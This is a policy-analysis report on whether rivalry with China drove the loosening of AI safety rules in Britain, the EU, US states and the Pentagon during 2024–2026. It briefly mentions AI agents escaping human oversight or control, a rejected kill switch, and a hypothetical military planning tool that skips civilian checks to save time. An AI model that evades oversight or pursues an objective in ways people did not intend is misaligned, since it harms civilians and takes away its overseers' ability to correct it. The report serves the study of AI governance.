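The institute's published work has also stayed close to its original purpose. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the institute found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete by itself had been doubling every eight months, and that the doubling time had fallen below five months by February 2026. It also warned that AI could soon improve faster than people's ability to oversee it. Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who took office in 2026, relied on this advice when he called for international guardrails on 30 November.

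When British officials do name China, they usually describe it as a threat. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre warned that Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its infrastructure within two years, and that China was probably the best equipped to carry one out. This fear is a reason to test more models, including Chinese ones.

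The institute's weakness is that it still has no legal right to access models. The Trump administration at one point blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing frontier models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Narayan announced on 12 October that testing had resumed, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A law could at least have required companies that supply Britain to cooperate.

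### The missing frontier AI bill

The Labour Party promised such a law before it won the 2024 election, and ministers repeated the promise in that summer's King's Speech, the annual list of planned legislation. In a later statement published by UK Parliament, before the institute changed its name, the government promised to place "binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems". The law would also have strengthened the institute.

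No government bill of this kind had appeared by the start of December 2026. Early in 2025, Labour sources told The Guardian that ministers were holding the bill back until at least the summer to please the Trump administration, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. This is the most direct evidence of a motive, but the sources were anonymous and described a delay of a few months, so it cannot by itself explain why there was still no bill almost two years later.

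The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, announced 37 bills, none of them on AI safety. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, called the omission notable. DLA Piper's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) explains that the government chose instead to put AI provisions into bills on particular sectors.

One of the 37, the Regulating for Growth Bill, would let businesses in any part of the economy test new products under temporarily relaxed rules. The bill fits the growth explanation well because it would loosen rules outside AI too. In a briefing quoted in Privacy Laws & Business' *New regulatory sandbox powers* (2026), the government argued that such flexibility "drives competitiveness" and gave Singapore and Canada as its foreign examples.

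Narayan gave another reason in the autumn. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that its copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, said Narayan was overstating the law, because a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil suit, not a ban. Even if Narayan were right, his argument would cover only models trained in Britain. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) points out that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models elsewhere.

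Four days after Breese's article appeared, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that his speech contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". The following week the government did propose a new power in an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* dates the amendment to 19 October and notes that further regulations and an industry consultation would have to follow.

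Critics disagree about how far the clause reaches:

- Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, fears that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse. If an energy company used an AI model, its developer could count as a critical supplier.
- Miller, in *Cyber security*, thinks the clause too weak. He understands it as a power to gather information after an incident in which people lost oversight or control of an AI agent, with near misses reported voluntarily if at all. He works for a company that monitors such agents, so he has an interest in stricter rules.

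Much will depend on the later regulations, but the clause concerns the security of essential services, and neither account describes a general duty to test a frontier model before release. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* reports that the government also rejected a proposed "kill switch", arguing that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere.

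Smith worries most about access to foreign models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU. This gives ministers a practical reason to hesitate that has little to do with overtaking China. But Britain had no frontier AI law at the time, so such a law cannot be the only cause of the delays.

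Pressure for a full bill has grown in Parliament. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* describes a bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel that would prohibit superintelligence but lacks government support and is unlikely to pass. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of any power to see a model or halt its deployment. It wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session and a regulator separate from the institute, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. On 30 November, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham promised to pass the cyber bill and to seek an international agreement on AI safety in 2027, but he did not announce an AI Safety and Security Bill.

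### The EU's AI Liability Directive

The EU, unlike Britain, already had a general AI law. The European Commission, its executive, had proposed a second law in September 2022, the AI Liability Directive, to help people harmed by AI claim compensation. A job applicant rejected by faulty software, for example, can seldom see how the software worked, and so can seldom prove that it caused the rejection. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output, unless the company showed otherwise.

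The Commission announced in its work programme of 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Vance gave his speech in Paris the same day. The Commission must have prepared its programme before he spoke, so the speech did not cause the withdrawal, though Washington's views were already well known. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, denied that the EU was loosening its digital rules because of American pressure and said it was doing so because it wanted to be competitive. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the directive, blamed industry lobbyists for the withdrawal.

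Neither explanation involves China, and the official one is plausible. In 2024 the EU had updated its general law on defective products to cover software, including AI, which made a second liability law look less necessary to some governments. The withdrawal did not affect that update, which helps people who suffer injury, damaged property or lost data but does little for the rejected job applicant.

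### The Digital Omnibus

The larger European retreat concerned the AI Act itself. An omnibus is a law that amends several others at once. The Commission proposed this one on 19 November 2025, and it has been in force since July 2026. It postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, which include risk management, good-quality data, record-keeping and human oversight:

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
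|---|---|---|
| AI used in sensitive decisions, such as hiring, credit, education and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| AI built into products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The Act classifies a system as "high-risk" by its use, not its capability, so a simple program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk. Frontier models fall under a separate part of the Act.

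The Commission's main reason for the delay was practical. European standards bodies had missed their 2025 deadline for writing the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow to show compliance, and some member states had been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the duties. The Commission also argued more broadly for simplification and estimated that its digital proposals would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. The late standards justify some delay, but they do not show that the Act was too strict.

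The wish to simplify came largely from *The Future of European Competitiveness*, a report that Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote for the Commission in September 2024. Draghi traced much of Europe's productivity gap with the United States to its weak technology sector and criticised the burden of overlapping digital rules, including the AI Act. He made closing the innovation gap "with the US and China" a priority, but on productivity and digital technology he compared Europe mostly with the United States, and he discussed China more as a competitor in cars and clean energy. A year later he called for a pause in the high-risk duties until their drawbacks were better understood.

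Draghi finished his report before Trump's election and before DeepSeek released R1. The timing test therefore rules out both events as causes of the simplification programme, but not of the postponement, which the Commission proposed more than a year after the report.

### Pressure from companies and from Washington

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral, publicly urged the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. The next day a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause. The Commission proposed one four and a half months later, after Draghi's appeal and with the standards still unfinished. The companies had cited global competition, but they also wanted relief from a cost they would have faced regardless of what China did.

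Their letter asked for a delay to the duties on both general-purpose models and high-risk systems, but the Commission let the general-purpose duties begin on schedule in August 2025.

American pressure was just as public. Trump complained in January 2025 that EU fines on American technology companies were "a form of taxation", and TechRepublic reported that Meta planned to take its objections to European rules directly to him. That August he threatened new tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American firms. In November, five days after the Commission proposed the omnibus, Lutnick visited Brussels and linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules.

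This pressure from Washington does not seem to have decided the matter. If it had, the Commission would probably have given way on the rules Washington disliked most, which were mainly its laws on online content, digital markets and taxation. American diplomats also objected in April 2025 to the AI Act's draft code of practice for general-purpose models, which mainly affected American developers, but the Commission published the code in July. Its delay to the Act's high-risk duties did help American firms, but European manufacturers had asked for it too.

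The rules for general-purpose models have since become stronger. Article 55 of the AI Act, as summarised by TechRadar, obliges developers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk, protect the model against attack and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order, poses such a risk. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or recall it, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither Biden's order nor any British law contained comparable powers over frontier models.

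The EU postponed its rules on AI in hiring, policing and medical devices but kept its rules on frontier developers. That is hard to reconcile with the argument from competition with China, because a government that feared losing a contest over frontier AI would have loosened the rules on frontier developers first.

### Did the rivalry reach Europe through Washington?

The American contest with China moved Europe indirectly only if Washington pressed Europe because of China and Europe yielded. There is good evidence that Washington pressed the EU, and some evidence, from the anonymous Labour sources, that Britain yielded. The evidence that Washington applied pressure because of China is much weaker. American officials complained mainly about fines, taxes and the treatment of American companies, and a president who wanted to protect those companies would have made the same complaints even if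 China had no AI industry.

A defender of the rivalry explanation can answer that the Trump administration regarded American technology companies as national assets in the contest with China, and so saw a European fine on Google as helping China. If so, rivalry could have shaped trade policy even when officials mentioned only money. But the same reasoning would explain almost any favour the government did for an American company, so it is weak evidence here. Instructions to American negotiators that named China as the reason for targeting European AI rules would be much stronger evidence.

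China has a minor place in the official reasons for all four decisions:

| Decision | Main official reasons | Mention of China |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming of Britain's institute | Security, crime, growth | None; Kyle cited DeepSeek once |
| No British frontier AI bill | Rules for each sector instead; existing law; growth | None as a reason |
| Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive | No prospect of agreement | None as a reason |
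| Delay of the EU's high-risk duties | Late standards, simplification, lower costs | Indirect, through Draghi's report |

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea and Japan face more direct industrial competition from China than Britain does, and both passed AI laws in these years. South Korea's parliament adopted its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect in January 2026, a year after DeepSeek released R1. It requires developers to assess and manage the risks of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the threshold Biden had used. The government promised not to impose fines for at least a year, and the maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000.

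Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, is milder still. Under the act, companies are asked to cooperate with the government, and officials can investigate misuse of AI and advise companies, but there are no fines. Its main purpose is to encourage AI research and use.

Competition from nearby China therefore did not stop either country from legislating, and South Korea kept a binding duty on frontier developers after R1 appeared. But both laws require so little that they do not show whether a stricter one would have survived.

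### The grades for Britain and the EU

For Britain, rivalry with China was *mostly justification*, and ministers seldom used it even to justify their decisions. Kyle would probably have renamed the institute without it, to support growth, clarify the institute's focus and maintain good relations with Washington. This judgement is less certain for the bill that ministers did not introduce. Rivalry would be a contributing cause if government papers showed that American officials had asked ministers to drop the bill because of China, and that ministers would otherwise have introduced it.

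The EU's grade is also *mostly justification*, with more confidence. The late standards, requests from European companies and a productivity gap with the United States would probably have led the Commission to postpone the high-risk duties even without competition from China. China strengthened the sense that Europe was falling behind. The grade would rise if drafts from the autumn of 2025 showed that the Commission refused a delay until someone raised Chinese progress.

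## Why did Washington try to stop US states from regulating AI?

While Britain and the European Union were loosening or postponing AI rules, the US government had few to loosen, because Congress had never passed a law on frontier models and Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI. State legislatures were writing AI laws instead, and from the spring of 2025 Republican leaders in Congress and the White House tried to stop them.

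Federal officials who opposed state AI laws wanted *preemption*, which means that federal law overrides state law. Congress can preempt state laws by passing a statute, but a president cannot do so by executive order alone. A state law that makes AI companies test their models or report accidents is that state's safety commitment, and by overriding it the federal government would force the state to retreat from that commitment.

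### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed the first major bill on frontier models, SB 1047, in August 2024. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote it. The bill would have required developers of the largest models, and the companies supplying their computing power, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

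Business opponents worried mostly about California's economy. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber, said the bill would have put California's place as "the global hub of innovation" at tremendous risk. OpenAI warned that engineers would leave the state, and argued that the federal government should handle the national security questions raised by frontier models.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill selected models. Because it used the cost and amount of computation needed to build them, it would have imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system but missed smaller, specialised models that might prove just as dangerous. He did not mention China. He also rejected the view that states should leave national security to Washington, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress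 did nothing.

Newsom also had an economic motive, since by his own count California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Growth and lobbying are therefore plausible causes of the veto. This motive isn't evidence that rivalry with China was a cause, and Newsom didn't cite that rivalry to justify the veto.

A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter bill by Wiener that requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. If fear of China had been behind the veto, DeepSeek's release of R1 in the meantime should have made him less willing to regulate.

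### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote the Senate's version. It tied $500 million in new federal broadband money to the moratorium, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reported that the moratorium was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and that the White House advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks supported it.

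Supporters of light regulation made the race argument repeatedly that spring. *The AI Race Isn't Real*, a Homeland Security News Wire essay that rejects the argument, collects several examples. Cruz said the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation", not to burden developers with European-style rules. The head of a technology trade group called the moratorium "important in the race against China". A lobbyist said that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down". Advertisements for the moratorium warned that "we can't let China get the upper hand".

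OpenAI had made a similar case to the White House in March, when the administration asked for suggestions for its AI Action Plan. The company wanted relief from the hundreds of AI bills before state legislatures, and offered voluntary cooperation with the federal government in return. It argued that DeepSeek's progress showed that America's lead was narrow and shrinking. It also cited the risk of losing that lead to argue for the right to train models on copyrighted material, which would have been worth a great deal to OpenAI regardless of what Chinese companies did.

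Republican senators split over the pause despite the argument about a race with China. Axios (2025) reported that some thought their own states had valuable AI laws, and disliked the risk to popular internet grants. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee first agreed with Cruz on a compromise that would have cut the pause to five years and exempted certain state laws, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy, but she then withdrew. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* quotes her as saying the clause could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives".

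On 1 July 2025 the Republican-controlled Senate voted 99 to 1 for Blackburn's amendment to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, cast the only vote to keep it, according to Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025). The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other Republicans who supported the moratorium voted to remove it once it was clear they would lose.

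Cruz afterwards blamed people and groups who "hated the moratorium", including China. PBS noted that he left out the many Republican state legislators, attorneys general and governors who had opposed it. Concern about competition with China did not lead every senator to support the moratorium. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate's Democrats, had warned that if America fell behind China on AI it would fall behind "everywhere", but he still voted to remove the clause.

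### "Winning the Race"

Three weeks after the vote, on 23 July 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan under the title *Winning the Race*. The plan's website, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, opens with the claim that America is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan is a list of instructions to agencies. Many loosen rules, but others keep or strengthen safety work, as the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) shows.

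| Subject | Instruction to agencies | Rival named in that passage? |
|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds, and limit the money if the rules may hinder its use | No; "global leadership" |
| Federal rules | Find and revise or repeal those that unnecessarily hinder AI | No; "global leadership" |
| Consumer protection cases | Review investigations begun under Biden, and seek to undo past orders that unduly burden AI | No; "global leadership" |
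| NIST's guide to AI risk | Delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change | No |
| Chinese models | Evaluate them for Communist Party talking points and censorship | Yes, China |
| Frontier models | Test them with their developers for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks | Yes, "foreign adversaries" |
| Safety research | Fund work on how models reach their outputs, how to control them and how to make them resist attack | No |
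| Synthetic DNA | Make federally funded laboratories use suppliers that screen orders and customers, with enforcement | No |

Biden had already made DNA screening a condition of research funding. Trump's officials proposed a stricter rule, with enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

Where the plan discusses rivals, it mostly proposes that the government do more. It says the dangers in American frontier models are probably "a preview" of what adversaries will soon possess, which makes competition a reason for testing. The passage on red tape mentions only leadership, not rivalry. The plan's title and opening line do apply the rivalry argument to the whole document, but they are too general to show why officials chose these particular cuts, and competition with China has little to do with deleting climate change from a guide to risk.

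The plan was milder toward the states than the moratorium. It told agencies to withhold some money, but also not to interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation. The White House may not have wanted to repeat the fight after the moratorium's 99 to 1 defeat.

### The executive order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wrote that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that to win it, companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". Excessive state regulation, he wrote, "thwarts this imperative". He did not name China, but China was almost certainly the main adversary he had in mind.

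He then made three complaints about state laws. He said that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. He also said that some states force companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, citing a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms, and that some states regulate conduct beyond their own borders. None of these complaints depends on competition with China, and the one about bias repeats what he and his party had said about Biden's order.

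The order used several kinds of pressure:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose the part of their federal broadband money not meant for building networks.
- Other agencies had to examine whether they could withhold grants from states that passed such laws or refused to suspend them.
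- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Trump had let the federal reporting rule lapse eleven months earlier.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that alter a model's "truthful outputs".
- Two White House advisers had to draft a preemption law for Congress. It could not touch otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centres, or a state's own purchase and use of AI.

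The exemptions are hard to reconcile with the race argument. Complying with child-safety rules can cost a chatbot company as much as filing incident reports, so a government concerned only with speed would have tried to override both. But after Blackburn's revolt, exempting child safety made obvious political sense.

### What the states did

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. Most concerned particular uses of AI rather than frontier models.

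States kept enacting AI laws after the December order. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed her state's frontier safety law, the RAISE Act, about a week later, and Illinois now has a frontier safety law as well. In Connecticut, CCIA asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto SB 5, a broad AI law, arguing that it would fragment the rules. He signed it anyway, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

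The administration had more success in Utah, where Republicans control the legislature. Doug Fiefia, a Republican and former Google sales manager, had proposed a bill requiring large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable" bill, which died there. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then beat a sitting Republican senator in a primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

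Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act, the law Trump had singled out, under pressure from lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. Governor Jared Polis signed the new version in May 2026, before any court had ruled. It relies mainly on giving people notice, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) also reports that the FTC took its first step in July by asking for comments on a draft statement that federal regulation overrides laws like Colorado's where they conflict. EPIC replied that the agency had no such power.

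### The cost of fifty rulebooks

Companies have a better argument against state laws than the race with China. A firm that sells one product nationwide may have to comply with fifty sets of state rules, which can conflict. At a debate reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who runs the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said that some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He added that differing rules burden small firms most, and that these firms might withdraw from some states.

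These costs are real, but their size is uncertain. CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that, or 94 per cent, is extra tax revenue he expected from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on CCIA's assumptions about growth, and is weak evidence of what a company spends to comply with different state laws.

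The argument about small firms is also weaker against frontier safety laws than against laws like Colorado's. Fiefia's bill would not have applied to small start-ups, because it covered only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it put the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year.

The argument against conflicting state laws doesn't depend on competition with China. If every AI company in the world were American, those laws would still cost money, and Congress would still have a reason to replace them with one law. A federal law copied from the toughest state would end the patchwork just as well as a weak one. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, argued at the same debate that Congress should match the strongest state protections.

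The patchwork argument supports a single standard, but Trump asked for one that was also "minimally burdensome". The case for light rules needs a separate reason, which could be competition with China, the wish for growth, dislike of regulation or the interests of the companies concerned. The White House tends to make both arguments together, so the weaker case for light rules benefits from the stronger case for uniform ones.

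### Campaign money

In August 2025, after the moratorium had failed, technology investors started a political fund called Leading the Future. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Fortune (2025) reported that the fund started with $100 million and would oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China.

The fund's core is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections so long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It had raised $75.5 million by 31 March 2026, including $75 million from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Brockman and his wife Anna, according to federal filings collected in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The super PAC and its affiliates said they had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over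 $50 Million* (2026) linked the money to the industry's effort to fend off state rules.

AI money also backed candidates who wanted stricter regulation, through Public First, a group that Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei helped to fund. Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the 2026 elections, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The two groups fought hardest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress in Manhattan. He lost the Democratic primary in June, after Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

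Both groups later claimed success, but their records prove little about voters. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won seats in Congress, many in safe districts, and ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. An Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) found that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

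This campaign money came too late to have caused the moratorium or the Action Plan. Ordinary lobbying is a more likely cause, since Microsoft and Meta wanted the moratorium and OpenAI had asked for relief from state bills months before the plan appeared. Leading the Future could have influenced the December order, though no published document shows that it did.

### Voters and the new Congress

The public seems to care less about speed than Leading the Future's donors do. In a Gallup survey of about 3,100 American adults in the spring of 2025, 80 per cent preferred that the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred that it develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Some people might have answered differently if Gallup had asked them to weigh rules against a Chinese lead in AI instead of slower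 development.

In NBC's exit poll for the November 2026 elections, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. These answers show unease, but not whether people prefer state or federal rules, and some voters were probably thinking of electricity bills.

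Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's law, both won House seats.

The results changed the leading bills on state laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had published their draft of the Great American AI Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). For three years, the draft would have overridden state laws on how companies build models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. Twelve days later, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter opposing the freeze. Fiefia said in December that "three years is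 a lifetime in AI."

Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into separate bills. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven had cleared a House committee, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte and Trahan put the safety rules in another bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. It would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent audits. The Commerce Secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". In return, states could not impose new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits or incident reporting. When he introduced the bill, Obernolte spoke of clear rules and of keeping the United States "the global leader in AI" (quoted in Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to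 set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan published an outline that replaced this limit with "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. California and New York could still go further than the federal law, but companies would be left with some of the patchwork of state laws they complain about. Obernolte had not agreed to the change by the start of December, and Trump could veto whatever the new Congress passes.

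Many members of the new majority want both firmer AI rules and tougher policy toward China. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, supports tighter limits on chip sales to China, as does the outgoing Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson.

### How much of the campaign was about China?

Competition with China was mostly a justification for the federal campaign against state AI laws rather than a motive, but this is less clear than it was for the revocation of Biden's order. Congress took up the moratorium months after DeepSeek released R1, so competition could have been a motive. This time, Trump also included the argument about the race with China in his order on state laws.

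Even so, the other causes seem sufficient to explain the effort. Large companies wanted one light set of rules for commercial reasons, Trump disliked how Colorado's law treated bias, and his complaints about the patchwork of state laws and interstate commerce would apply even without a foreign competitor. In the same month as the order, his administration also agreed to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to approved Chinese customers. The race argument had its best chance to change an outcome in the Senate in July 2025, but it failed even though its supporters had the White House, the largest technology companies and a Republican majority behind them.

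Competition with China would count as a contributing cause if White House papers showed that Sacks or Kratsios had been content to leave the states alone and turned to preemption because of Chinese progress. If Utah's senators dropped Fiefia's bill because the administration persuaded them that the bill would help China, and not because a Republican White House had told them to, then the argument did stop at least one state from legislating.

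## Did competition with China loosen the limits on military AI?

Competition with China should matter more in military AI than in any other field. An army whose software is worse than its enemy's may lose a battle, which is more serious than the customers a company may lose by spending an extra month testing a chatbot. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth loosened some of the Pentagon's limits on AI in 2026, he described military AI as a race.

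### The limits at the end of 2024

The main American rule on autonomous weapons was a Pentagon directive from 2012, which Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reissued in January 2023. An autonomous weapon, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. The 2023 version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires designers to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and to test weapons under realistic conditions. A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time and area its operators intended must break off or get further instructions.

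Most new autonomous weapons need approval twice, before formal development and again before troops receive them. Each time, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles. The directive does not cover cyberweapons.

The directive sets a procedure, but it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the revision, told Breaking Defense (2023). Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, points out that the phrase "appropriate levels" has lacked a clear definition.

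A framework attached to Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 set a second group of limits. It banned some uses, such as using AI to remove humans from the steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For other high-impact uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system and keep people in charge of it.

On 16 November 2024, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement was short, and neither side could verify that the other was complying. But the two rivals had accepted the same limit on military AI, though only for the use that would be most dangerous to both.

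### Hegseth's memorandum

Hegseth signed his AI strategy for the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Pentagon, on 9 January 2026. It was one of three coordinated memoranda from that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). He ordered an "AI-first" fighting force and told staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

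AI researchers and CNAS (2026), a Washington defence think tank, define alignment as making a system pursue the objectives people intend. For example, a planning tool that commanders asked to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it would be misaligned if it saved time by skipping the check for nearby civilians. Hegseth did not define the word, and elsewhere in the memorandum he used "align" for policies that agree with each other, so he could conceivably have meant that offices need not all agree before acting. The technical meaning is more likely because the passage is about deploying AI quickly. CNAS reads it that way, and The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that a later strategy for warships and Marine units repeats the trade-off.

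Most of the memorandum consists of orders to speed up:

- The department must be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.
- Seven "pace-setting projects" must each show results to users within six months. One is developing AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Another gives leading American models to three million military and civilian staff.
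- A "Barrier Removal Board" meets every month and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Hegseth named testing and certification among the areas where staff should eliminate "blockers", and told them to weigh risks "as if we were at war".
- Within 180 days, officials must write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, so that suppliers cannot forbid uses that the law allows.

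Hegseth mentioned neither nuclear weapons nor the directive on autonomous weapons. Because the directive is Pentagon policy, not a statute, the new board could in principle waive the reviews the directive requires, though there is no public sign that it has.

### What became of the safeguards

Trump went further than Hegseth on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded Biden's national security memorandum "and associated guidance", which appears to include the framework. If it does, the framework's written ban on removing humans from nuclear decisions has also ended, unless the classified annex that Trump ordered restores it. He also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive on autonomous weapons.

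| Safeguard | Hegseth's memorandum, January 2026 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directive on autonomous weapons | No mention | In force; the update was due in early September but does not seem to have appeared |
| Testing before use | A possible "blocker" | Required by Trump's memorandum; the Pentagon has proposed cutting its testing office's budget by two-thirds |
| Pentagon guidelines on responsible AI | Must conform to the memorandum | Still in place, unevenly followed |
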